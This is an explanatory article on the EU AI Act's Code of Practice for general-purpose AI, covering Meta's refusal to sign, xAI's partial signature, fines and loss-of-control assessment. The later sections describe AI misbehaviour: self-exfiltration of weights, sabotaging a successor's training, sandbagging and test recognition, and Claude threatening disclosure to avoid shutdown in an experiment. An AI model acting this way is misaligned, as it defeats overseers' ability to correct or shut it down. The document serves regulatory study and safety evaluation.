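# Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

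## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the Code of Practice

On 18 July 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would not sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). On 31 July 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, one of the Code's three chapters. Signing is voluntary, but both companies must still obey the law behind the Code, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689).

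The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers finished products, such as software that sorts job applicants, but one chapter covers the large models that other companies build such products on, and the Code belongs to that chapter. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models. Meta announced its refusal to sign in a LinkedIn post by its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, which the French law firm UGGC Avocats (2025) reprinted a few days later. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI's signature on a separate line below the companies that signed the whole text.

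### What every developer must do

According to UGGC Avocats, the law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other companies' products. The language models behind ChatGPT and Grok are clear examples. The definition contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in guidelines. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs) and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a repost of the Commission's notice. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. The total for a training run grows with the size of the model and the amount of data, so it is a rough measure of scale.

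The legal term for a developer is "provider", and a company takes on a provider's duties when it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission explained in its questions and answers on *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that this includes building a model into one's own product, so a company that offers only a chatbot has the same duties as one that releases the model itself. Purely internal use is exempt if it affects nobody's rights and is not essential to a product or service for others, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the most capable class.

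Article 53 of the Act places four main duties on developers (current wording in European Commission, *Article 53*). A developer must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations, though trade secrets remain protected. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a technical means of recognising and respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, using a template from the AI Office.

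Developers are exempt from both documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make public its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers based outside the EU, as Meta and xAI are, must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, according to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

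### The further duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of the non-profit's online edition of the Act, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and a model that qualified two years ago might not qualify on capability today.

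Because capability is hard to measure, and therefore easy to dispute, the legislators had the law presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a hundred times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. The developer of a language model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP therefore normally has only the duties in Article 53, while the developer of one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP also has those in Article 55, unless it can rebut the presumption. An annex to the Act also contains broader criteria for designating a model.

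A developer above the line must notify the Commission. Article 55 then adds four duties to those of Article 53:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that it may pose;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- keep an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The number of companies this covers depends on the threshold, and the chairs who drafted the relevant chapter of the Code were uneasy about it from the start. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, opens with a July 2025 statement in which the chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. The threshold suited the Act when only a handful of models exceeded it, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would do so within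 a few years, many of them well behind the frontier by then. They were concerned that a fixed threshold would eventually apply commitments written for a few very large laboratories to much smaller ones. They asked the Commission to raise or replace the figure, to give developers a fast way to contest the presumption, and to state publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

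### Why the detail went into a code

Article 55 obliges a developer to evaluate its model but leaves open which tests to run, how thorough they must be, and what result should delay a release. In EU product law, such details usually come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by the European standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The duties for general-purpose models would start in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the arrival of the standards at August 2027 or later.

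Codes of practice under Article 56 fill that gap. The Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating these codes, which should cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described the Code as something developers could rely on to demonstrate compliance until a suitable standard existed. Developers that do not rely on it must show compliance through "alternative adequate means".

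Experts can also revise a code without reopening the Act, which is useful in a field where test methods change every few months. The chairs recommended reviewing the code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, also simplified the procedure by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the obligations and publish its assessment.

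### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and divided them into four working groups. According to a European Commission description of the process, the office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied, and participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Work began on 30 September 2024. The first draft appeared on 14 November and the second on 19 December, when around 1,000 stakeholders were taking part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The stakeholders included member states' representatives and international observers, and the developers had separate workshops.

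A third draft followed in March 2025, with written feedback due by 30 March. The European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reported that the original plan was to finish four rounds of drafting by April. The final text came out on 10 July, about nine months after the chairs were appointed and about three weeks before the duties began.

*Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, includes the complaint that developers of general-purpose models made up only about 4% of the stakeholders, although they would have to follow the result. The article also cites the Act, under which the AI Office may invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". The percentage alone is limited evidence of an imbalance, because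 4% of 1,000 is about 40 participants, several times the number of companies the chairs thought they were writing the safety chapter for, and developers also had their own workshops. It also doesn't show whose comments changed the text.

The Code has three chapters, which their drafters wrote separately. Two are for every developer of a general-purpose model and correspond to Article 53:

- The Transparency chapter comes with a form on which a developer can record the information that the Act requires about a model.
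- The Copyright chapter turns the duty to have a policy into particular practices. As UGGC Avocats summarise them, these include respecting rightholders' reservations when gathering data, preventing output that infringes copyright, and giving rightholders a contact point for complaints.

The third is the Safety and Security chapter, which corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to developers of models with systemic risk. Three of the four working groups contributed to it. Its signatories commit to a written framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, including loss of control, which the Code defines as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is the chapter xAI signed.

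### The dispute over which risks count

The hardest argument during the drafting was about which harms a developer had to examine in every case. One camp wanted the chapter to concentrate on extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The other wanted equal standing for risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Both could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers risks to fundamental rights alongside those to public health and safety, but only where they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a fairly ordinary model can discriminate.

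The third draft leaned towards the first camp. Its compulsory list had four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It put risks to fundamental rights on a second list, for developers to consider where relevant. Civil-society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act. They argued that the drafters were making optional something legislators had written into the Act's definition.

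The final text is an uneven compromise. It keeps the same four risks, which every signatory of the chapter must assess. Signatories must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks, and fundamental rights are one of the categories they must consider. A developer can no longer treat fundamental rights as optional, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act endorsed the final text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* (2025).

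Some academic lawyers remain critical, mainly of the Act itself. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that research on finance has long traced systemic risk to the interaction of many parts, whereas the AI Act ties it to the capabilities of single models. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lists negative effects on fundamental rights and on elections as systemic risks in their own right. One of their examples is xAI's Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X. They attribute this harm to the combination of a model with a platform.

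The chairs feared that the 10^25 threshold would catch too many models. Hacker and colleagues also criticise it, arguing that it may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching large models that few institutions use. The drafters had little room to broaden the definition of systemic risk, because a code exists to help developers comply with the Act and could not give the term a broader meaning than the legislators did.

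### The timetable

The Commission confirmed its approval of the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect (Baker McKenzie, *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in*, 2025).

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for models that reach the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to enforce the duties |
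| 2 August 2027 | Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, developers of new models had binding duties but faced no enforcement by the Commission. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The last row comes from Article 111(3), in the version of the Act that the Future of Life Institute publishes. Under that article, a model that reached the market in July 2025 has a two-year grace period, while one that arrived a month later has none. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

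## What a developer gains by signing and what it must do if it does not

A developer has the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how the developer proves compliance and how closely the AI Office is likely to question it, and may reduce a fine. Google signed all three chapters, xAI signed one and Meta signed none.

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explained that developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53(1) and 55(1). The Code does not cover duties elsewhere in the Act, such as appointing an EU representative and notifying the Commission of a model above the compute threshold (within two weeks), which apply equally to all three companies. All three must also use the AI Office's template for the public summary of training content.

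### Signing creates no presumption of conformity

Descriptions of the Code often credit signatories with a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. What signatories get is weaker. Article 53(4), which the European Commission publishes in its current wording, contains three rules:

- A developer may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard comes out.
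- A developer that complies with a European harmonised standard has "the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question.
- A developer that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Article 55(2) applies the same rules to the duties for models with systemic risk. Recital 117, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, also makes the presumption depend on a harmonised standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission made the contrast explicit in its guidelines, which call a code of practice a temporary tool and attach the presumption to standards alone. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, but on this point they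 only restate the Act's text.

The difference between following a harmonised standard and following the Code matters when a developer and the regulator disagree, for example when the developer has run every safety test called for but the AI Office still considers the testing too weak for Article 55. A developer that followed a harmonised standard is presumed to have complied, and the Commission needs evidence to overturn that presumption. If the developer followed the Code instead, the Commission counts this in the developer's favour but weighs it along with all the other evidence.

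The Commission took the same position in July 2026 when it assessed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It concluded that businesses may rely on that code but that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*.

In practice, the Code probably gives developers more assurance than its legal status suggests. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have already assessed it as adequate. The Commission would therefore find it awkward to argue that a developer had followed the whole text and still broken the law. A dispute over whether the developer followed the Code is more likely.

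Once harmonised standards exist, Meta could obtain the presumption of conformity by complying with them, without signing the Code. Article 53(4) allows signatories to rely on the Code to show compliance only until then.

Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the 2026 amendments abolished the approval procedure. The outdated word probably changes nothing, because the guidelines had already attached the benefit to a code that the AI Office and the Board assess as adequate.

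### Signing the whole Code

To sign, a developer sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing. But the Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the Code when the duties began.

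Google benefits from signing only if it carries out the commitments in the chapters, because the form by itself proves nothing. It must record the required information about its models, adopt the copyright practices, and write and apply a safety framework.

These commitments are much more specific than the Act. Article 55 doesn't regulate who inside a company should manage systemic risks, for example, but Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that commitment, lists four responsibilities that a developer must define and allocate:

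- risk oversight;
- risk ownership;
- risk support and monitoring;
- risk assurance.

The developer must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Office can therefore check in Google's framework whether someone holds each responsibility. Commitment 8 also requires the developer to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is far harder to verify from a document. The report concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification, and supplies a detailed checklist. A single commitment needed a legal analysis more than a year after the Code came out, which suggests that signatories have less certainty than the Code's length might lead them to expect.

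For signatories such as Google, the European Commission has committed to focus its enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code. This is the main practical benefit of signing, because Google knows in advance what the AI Office will ask about first and the AI Office knows which documents to request. According to the Commission's page on the Code, signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. A signatory can raise an unclear measure there before it leads to a dispute.

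Signatories also got some leeway at the start, because the European Commission accepted that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, would take time to put in place. In its answers on signing, it promised that the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation immediately after signing as a broken commitment. The office would regard the developer as acting in good faith and help it to catch up.

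The European Commission's separate answers on its guidelines were worded more generously, omitting "necessarily", but they limited this treatment to the first year, after which the Commission would enforce full compliance. A company that signs now can hardly count on the same patience, because the Commission justified it by the Code's novelty and the Code is no longer new.

A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission mentions no notice period or penalty in its answers. Updates don't bind signatories automatically. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new text. If Google withdrew, its duties under the Act would continue, but it would have to prove compliance the same way as a company that had never signed.

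### Signing one chapter

According to the Commission, a developer that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help in demonstrating compliance "in that respect" but keeps it for the chapters it signs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same standing as Google on the duties in Article 55, and the AI Office checks its adherence to that chapter. On transparency and copyright, xAI has to show alternative adequate means of compliance, as Meta does.

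The Act has no provision for a developer of the most advanced models that accepts the safety commitments and declines the others, but the Commission accepted xAI's signature on those terms. Article 56(7) lets a developer whose models pose no systemic risk limit itself to the commitments for Article 53. Such a developer may also volunteer for the safety commitments, in which case the Commission expects it to specify which models they cover.

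The transparency half of xAI's task should be fairly simple. The Act already sets the minimum content of the technical documentation, and the Code's form is mainly a convenient way to record it. xAI can supply the same facts in its own format and explain where each required item appears.

Copyright is harder, because the Act says little about it and most of the detail is in the Code's copyright chapter, which xAI did not sign. A developer that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the Code.

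In a gap analysis on copyright, xAI could go through the practices in the Code's copyright chapter one at a time. If it already follows a practice, it would say so and supply evidence. If it does something different, it would describe the substitute and argue that the result satisfies the Act. If it does nothing, it would have to argue that the Act does not require the practice.

That last argument isn't hopeless. For example, the Copyright chapter calls for a contact point where rightholders can complain, but Article 53 doesn't mention one, so xAI could say that its policy complies with copyright law without it. A gap between a company's practice and the Code therefore doesn't by itself breach the law, but the company has to defend a choice that a signatory doesn't have to discuss.

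The Commission expects every developer outside the Code to explain how it complies with the Act, and it offers a gap analysis against the Code as one example of how to do so. A developer could instead start from the text of the Act and show how it meets each duty. But the AI Office has already accepted the Code as adequate, so it will probably compare the developer's measures with the Code itself if the developer does not.

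### Signing nothing

Meta has to make this case for every duty that applies to its models, including those in Article 55 if a model has systemic risk. It may design its own methods. The Commission then assesses whether they are adequate, but the Act does not define "adequate".

Meta, for example, has not committed to allocating the four internal responsibilities for risk listed in the Code. In a gap analysis, it might show that existing posts already cover them, or that a different structure gives equally good control. The AI Office would have to judge that different structure on its merits, which takes more information than checking a framework against a known list.

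The Commission cites the need for information to justify closer scrutiny of developers outside the Code. It warned that they may receive more requests, at any stage of a model's life, for information and for access to the model so that the AI Office can evaluate it. The AI Office will typically want more detail from them, including about changes made after release. A company that updates a model every few weeks could find reporting these changes a heavier burden than first explaining its methods.

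Meta would face some scrutiny even if it signed. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects every developer of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether it follows the Code or complies by other means. All of these developers must also report serious incidents, which the AI Office interprets to include serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. The latter is among the clearest examples of losing control of a model, and Meta would have to report it just as Google or xAI would.

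The Act requires the Commission to keep the documentation it receives under these duties confidential, including any trade secrets.

### What the Commission can fine, and how much

Declining to sign is not an offence. The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the rule on fines, which requires the Commission to find that a developer acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

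- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it failed to comply with a request for a document or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk;
- it failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

This list also does not include breaking a commitment in the Code. A signatory that ignores Commitment 8 weakens its evidence that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission would still need to establish an infringement of the Act before fining it.

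Most of the grounds for a fine concern how a developer responds to the regulator, so they can apply even if its model is safe. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to decide in advance who will answer formal requests and who will check the answers for accuracy, because a poor answer can itself lead to a fine. This preparation matters more to a company outside the Code, which may receive more requests.

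The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could exceed a small developer's entire annual revenue.

Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025:

0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion

A fine imposed in a later year would have a different ceiling, because the calculation uses the most recent full year's turnover.

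This figure is a poor guide to what Meta would pay. The ceiling depends on the size of Meta's whole business, which earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and not on the harm a model might do. The same ceiling applies to an incomplete answer and to the release of a dangerous model. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Commission has adopted a separate regulation on these proceedings, including limitation periods. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The power to fine is so new that there is no body of past decisions from which to estimate a typical amount.

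When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, Article 101 obliges it to take commitments under a code into account, but does not specify by how much. The guidelines say only that the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the developer has implemented them, depending on the circumstances. Google could therefore argue for a lower fine if it had followed the Code, but it could not expect a fixed reduction, and signing without implementing the commitments would help it little. xAI could make the same argument about safety, but it has no commitments under the Code's other two chapters to cite.

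Meta can also earn some credit without signing the code. Article 101 gives the same weight to commitments under Article 93(3) as to those made in the code. A developer of a model with systemic risk can offer Article 93(3) commitments while the AI Office is discussing a specific risk with it, so Meta could promise particular safeguards at that stage.

### How much a missing signature costs

A company as large as Meta arguably loses little by not signing. Its legal duties are the same either way, and it gives up no presumption of conformity, because signatories have none. The year of good-faith treatment for signatories is over. Signing might reduce a fine, but that is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be fined. Meta can also adopt whichever of the Code's measures suit it and explain how it otherwise complies. If that becomes too burdensome, it can sign later, since there is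 no deadline.

The AI Office's working methods support this view. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published for the start of enforcement, describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue is not enough. A company that has not signed the Code can take part in these dialogues. Staffing may also limit the extra scrutiny. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and costly institutions needed to oversee AI agents effectively. The paper is about systems that act with little human supervision, but examining a company's own safety methods takes much the same expertise.

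The opposite case is that a signatory can follow a published text that the regulator has already accepted, while Meta has to persuade the regulator that some other approach is "adequate". The obvious comparison is the text Meta rejected, so it may do much of the work the Code requires and then have to justify every difference in writing. Meta also has no signatory's seat in the Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the measures. The AI Office may later compare Meta's own measures with those in the Code.

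According to the Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed and are implementing the Code, so Meta is also in a small group. The AI Office therefore understands the signatories' methods better, and its open questions are likely to concern the few developers that have not signed. Answering each additional request takes engineers' and lawyers' time and carries its own risk of a fine. If the answers do not satisfy the AI Office, the Commission can require a developer to change a model or, in serious cases, withdraw it from the EU market. A withdrawal could hurt a company more than a fine if it builds one model into many products.

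The first formal requests for information offer some evidence of which case is nearer the truth. The AI Office sent them in late August 2026, on the 24th according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal dialogues. The reported reasons for choosing those companies were missing information and a lack of contact, not the absence of a signature. A non-signatory that publishes what the Act requires and keeps talking to the AI Office may therefore face fairly little extra burden. The burden grows if its safety methods differ greatly from the Code's, because it then has more to justify and the AI Office has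 more reason to test the model itself.

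## How the Code requires loss of control to be assessed

The word "reliably" makes the Code's definition of loss of control broad. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, humans need only lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that ignored a stop command in one task out of a thousand would arguably meet this definition, even if its operators regained control within minutes. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, uses a much narrower definition, which covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

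The chapter also names the sources from which the risk may emerge:

- misalignment, where the model's behaviour departs from what people intend or value;
- deception, meaning behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which includes under-performing in a test the model has recognised;
- self-reasoning, the ability to reason about itself and its situation;
- resistance to attempts to change its goals;
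- power-seeking, such as acquiring more access or computing power than a task needs;
- self-replication and self-improvement;
- creating or improving other AI systems without human direction.

Nearly all of the listed sources of loss of control are things a model does. Barrett and colleagues call this active loss of control and distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The Code's definition covers both because it depends on what humans are still able to do. But a developer that worked only from the list might never check whether anyone still reviews the model's work, since the level of human oversight appears in a separate appendix.

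### Four risks that every signatory assesses

Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess, along with harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gardhouse and colleagues call the four a "mandatory floor". A developer may conclude, after examining the nature and sources of any other risk, that it doesn't meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, but it can't exclude loss of control in this way.

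Loss of control also differs in kind from the other three risks, which involve "enabling" something, such as an attack or a campaign of manipulation. A tester can assess those by imagining a malicious person and measuring how much the model helps them. Loss of control can happen without a malicious person, so much of the usual testing method doesn't apply.

### From the framework to the scenarios

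Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model, Alder-4, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder-4 writes and runs software and can work unattended for a day. Alder's engineers already use it to maintain the code that will train its successor. Alder has signed the chapter and wants to release the model in the EU.

Alder first needs a safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Among other things, Alder must estimate in the framework, for each risk, when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. For loss of control, this means forecasting when a model might be able to work around its own supervision. Alder may give a range or a probability distribution, but it must explain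 its assumptions.

Well before release, Alder runs lighter tests at trigger points it chose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. These early tests matter a great deal because Alder-4 has access to the company's training code months before any customer uses it. But the full assessment is compulsory only before release and after certain later changes, and the lighter tests don't have to meet the chapter's standards of rigour. If Alder used a model only internally, it could therefore go a long time without testing it rigorously.

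Alder begins the full assessment by asking how loss of control could come about. The chapter's appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (what a model tends to do) and 13 other sources of risk, such as access to tools. Alder then has to write scenarios. In one, Alder-4 copies its weights to a rented server while doing maintenance on Alder's computers. In another, it alters its successor's training data so that the successor is harder to correct. In a third, the engineers gradually stop reading Alder-4's code because it has been so good for so long, and after a year nobody knows which changes to reverse.

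A team writing scenarios about nerve agents can start from known attacks, but researchers on loss of control disagree about what kind of event they are looking for. According to Barrett and colleagues, some focus on a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory, and others on humans gradually losing influence as societies come to depend on AI. The chapter calls for "appropriate" scenarios without specifying their number or type, so Alder could write only the first two and still claim to have done what it promised.

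### Evidence and tests

Alder must next gather evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, such as research papers, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. This gives Alder evidence that a harmless goal can lead a model to resist being switched off. It's poor evidence of how often Alder-4 would do so in ordinary use, because Anthropic constructed the situation and Alder-4 was trained differently.

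The chapter then requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its tools and set-up let it do) or effects, as well as open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Alder could test a capability by placing Alder-4 in a sealed network and instructing it to copy its weights out. To test a propensity, Alder could give the model an ordinary job that would go faster with the monitoring disabled, and see whether the model disables it. The chapter also suggests using "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw they want to study.

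Both kinds of test are unreliable if Alder-4 can recognise them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. If Alder-4 fails to copy the weights, it might lack the skill, or it might be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability. It might also behave well in propensity tests but not outside them.

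The chapter requires Alder to use techniques that minimise the model's under-performance and deception during testing, such as further training, different prompts and more computing time. At a minimum, Alder must get as much out of the model as a relevant malicious user could, and must test it with tools and software that match those real customers will give it. The first requirement is of little use in a scenario without a malicious user. The second helps more, because the model is less likely to recognise a test that closely resembles real work.

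A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose Alder runs 1,000 propensity tests and Alder-4 never disables the monitoring. By a standard statistical rule, Alder can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000:

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

If customers run a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 daily incidents. Even this weak assurance holds only if Alder-4 behaves the same way in tests and real tasks. If it can tell them apart, the thousand clean results are almost no evidence about the million real tasks.

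### Estimating a risk without a long record

Alder must now model the risk by tracing how each scenario could unfold, and estimate its probability and severity. Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of components. Barrett and colleagues report that some researchers think such methods cannot work for loss of control in complex systems that include AI. These systems can change their behaviour as they learn, and they can cause harm even when every part works as intended.

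Barrett and colleagues propose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each process, and looks for ways that control could become unsafe. At Alder, one such control is the engineer who approves code changes. The analyst would consider what happens if the engineer approves them too late, or based on a summary that Alder-4 wrote. This is a good way to find weak points, but it doesn't produce probabilities. Barrett and colleagues also limited their work to a simple type of control system and left out AI that improves itself, which the Code's definition includes as a source of loss of control.

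So Alder has to rely heavily on judgement for the numbers. Say it breaks the self-copying scenario into three conditions. Its experts put the chance that Alder-4 has the tendency at 1% to 10%, the chance that it then gets an opportunity within a year at 5% to 50%, and the chance that the safeguards then fail at 1% to 20%:

lowest estimate: 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

highest estimate: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

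The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest, although none of the three ranges looks absurd. Incidents and near misses can narrow the ranges, but there is no long record of comparable accidents to calculate a rate from, and each new model differs from the last.

The chapter doesn't require numbers, so Alder may describe the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". These words avoid false precision but could stand for either end of the range. For risks that science cannot yet assess completely, the chapter's recitals invoke the precautionary principle. That gives Alder a reason to lean towards the higher estimate, though no measure specifies how far.

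### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Alder compares its findings with the risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, be based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For most risks, a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but for the four specified risks it must use tiers.

Alder might define its top tier as models that can copy themselves to outside computers and keep running there without human help, which a test can measure. Two models with this ability could differ greatly in whether they would ever use it, but the chapter makes it optional to include propensities in the tiers. A tier based only on capability would include both models. This is cautious if the tier triggers strict safeguards, and it means Alder doesn't have to rely on propensity tests that the model might recognise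 as tests.

Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they set the risk tiers in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This does constrain developers, but less than CSET suggests. Alder may revise its framework if it records the changes and its reasons in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office. A company could therefore still raise its tolerance shortly before a release, but the regulator would have a written record of the change.

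Alder must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that a person or the model gets around. For loss of control, all three uncertainties are large, and the chapter gives no figure for the margin.

If the risk is acceptable with the margin included, Alder may proceed. If it isn't, or if it will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, Alder must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. The rule applies to further development and internal use as well as release.

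### Safeguards and outside evaluators

Alder can choose its safeguards. The chapter's examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, giving vetted users access first, and defending against the model's ability to subvert other safeguards. On security, the chapter treats AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, and calls for sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach.

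Some safeguards make later assessments harder. If Alder trains Alder-4 on examples of deceptive behaviour to stop such behaviour, the model may learn to avoid deception, or it may learn to avoid only the forms that Alder can detect. The chapter requires the developer to report the limitations of its safeguards, and gives the example of training that makes bad behaviour harder to spot in future.

Independent evaluators must also test the model. Alder has to give them enough time, information and access, including, as appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators are useful on loss of control because they have less reason to accept a reassuring result. But they face the same problem with models that recognise tests, and few may have the right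 skills. If Alder searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without independent evaluators but must count their absence as extra uncertainty.

### Reports and monitoring after release

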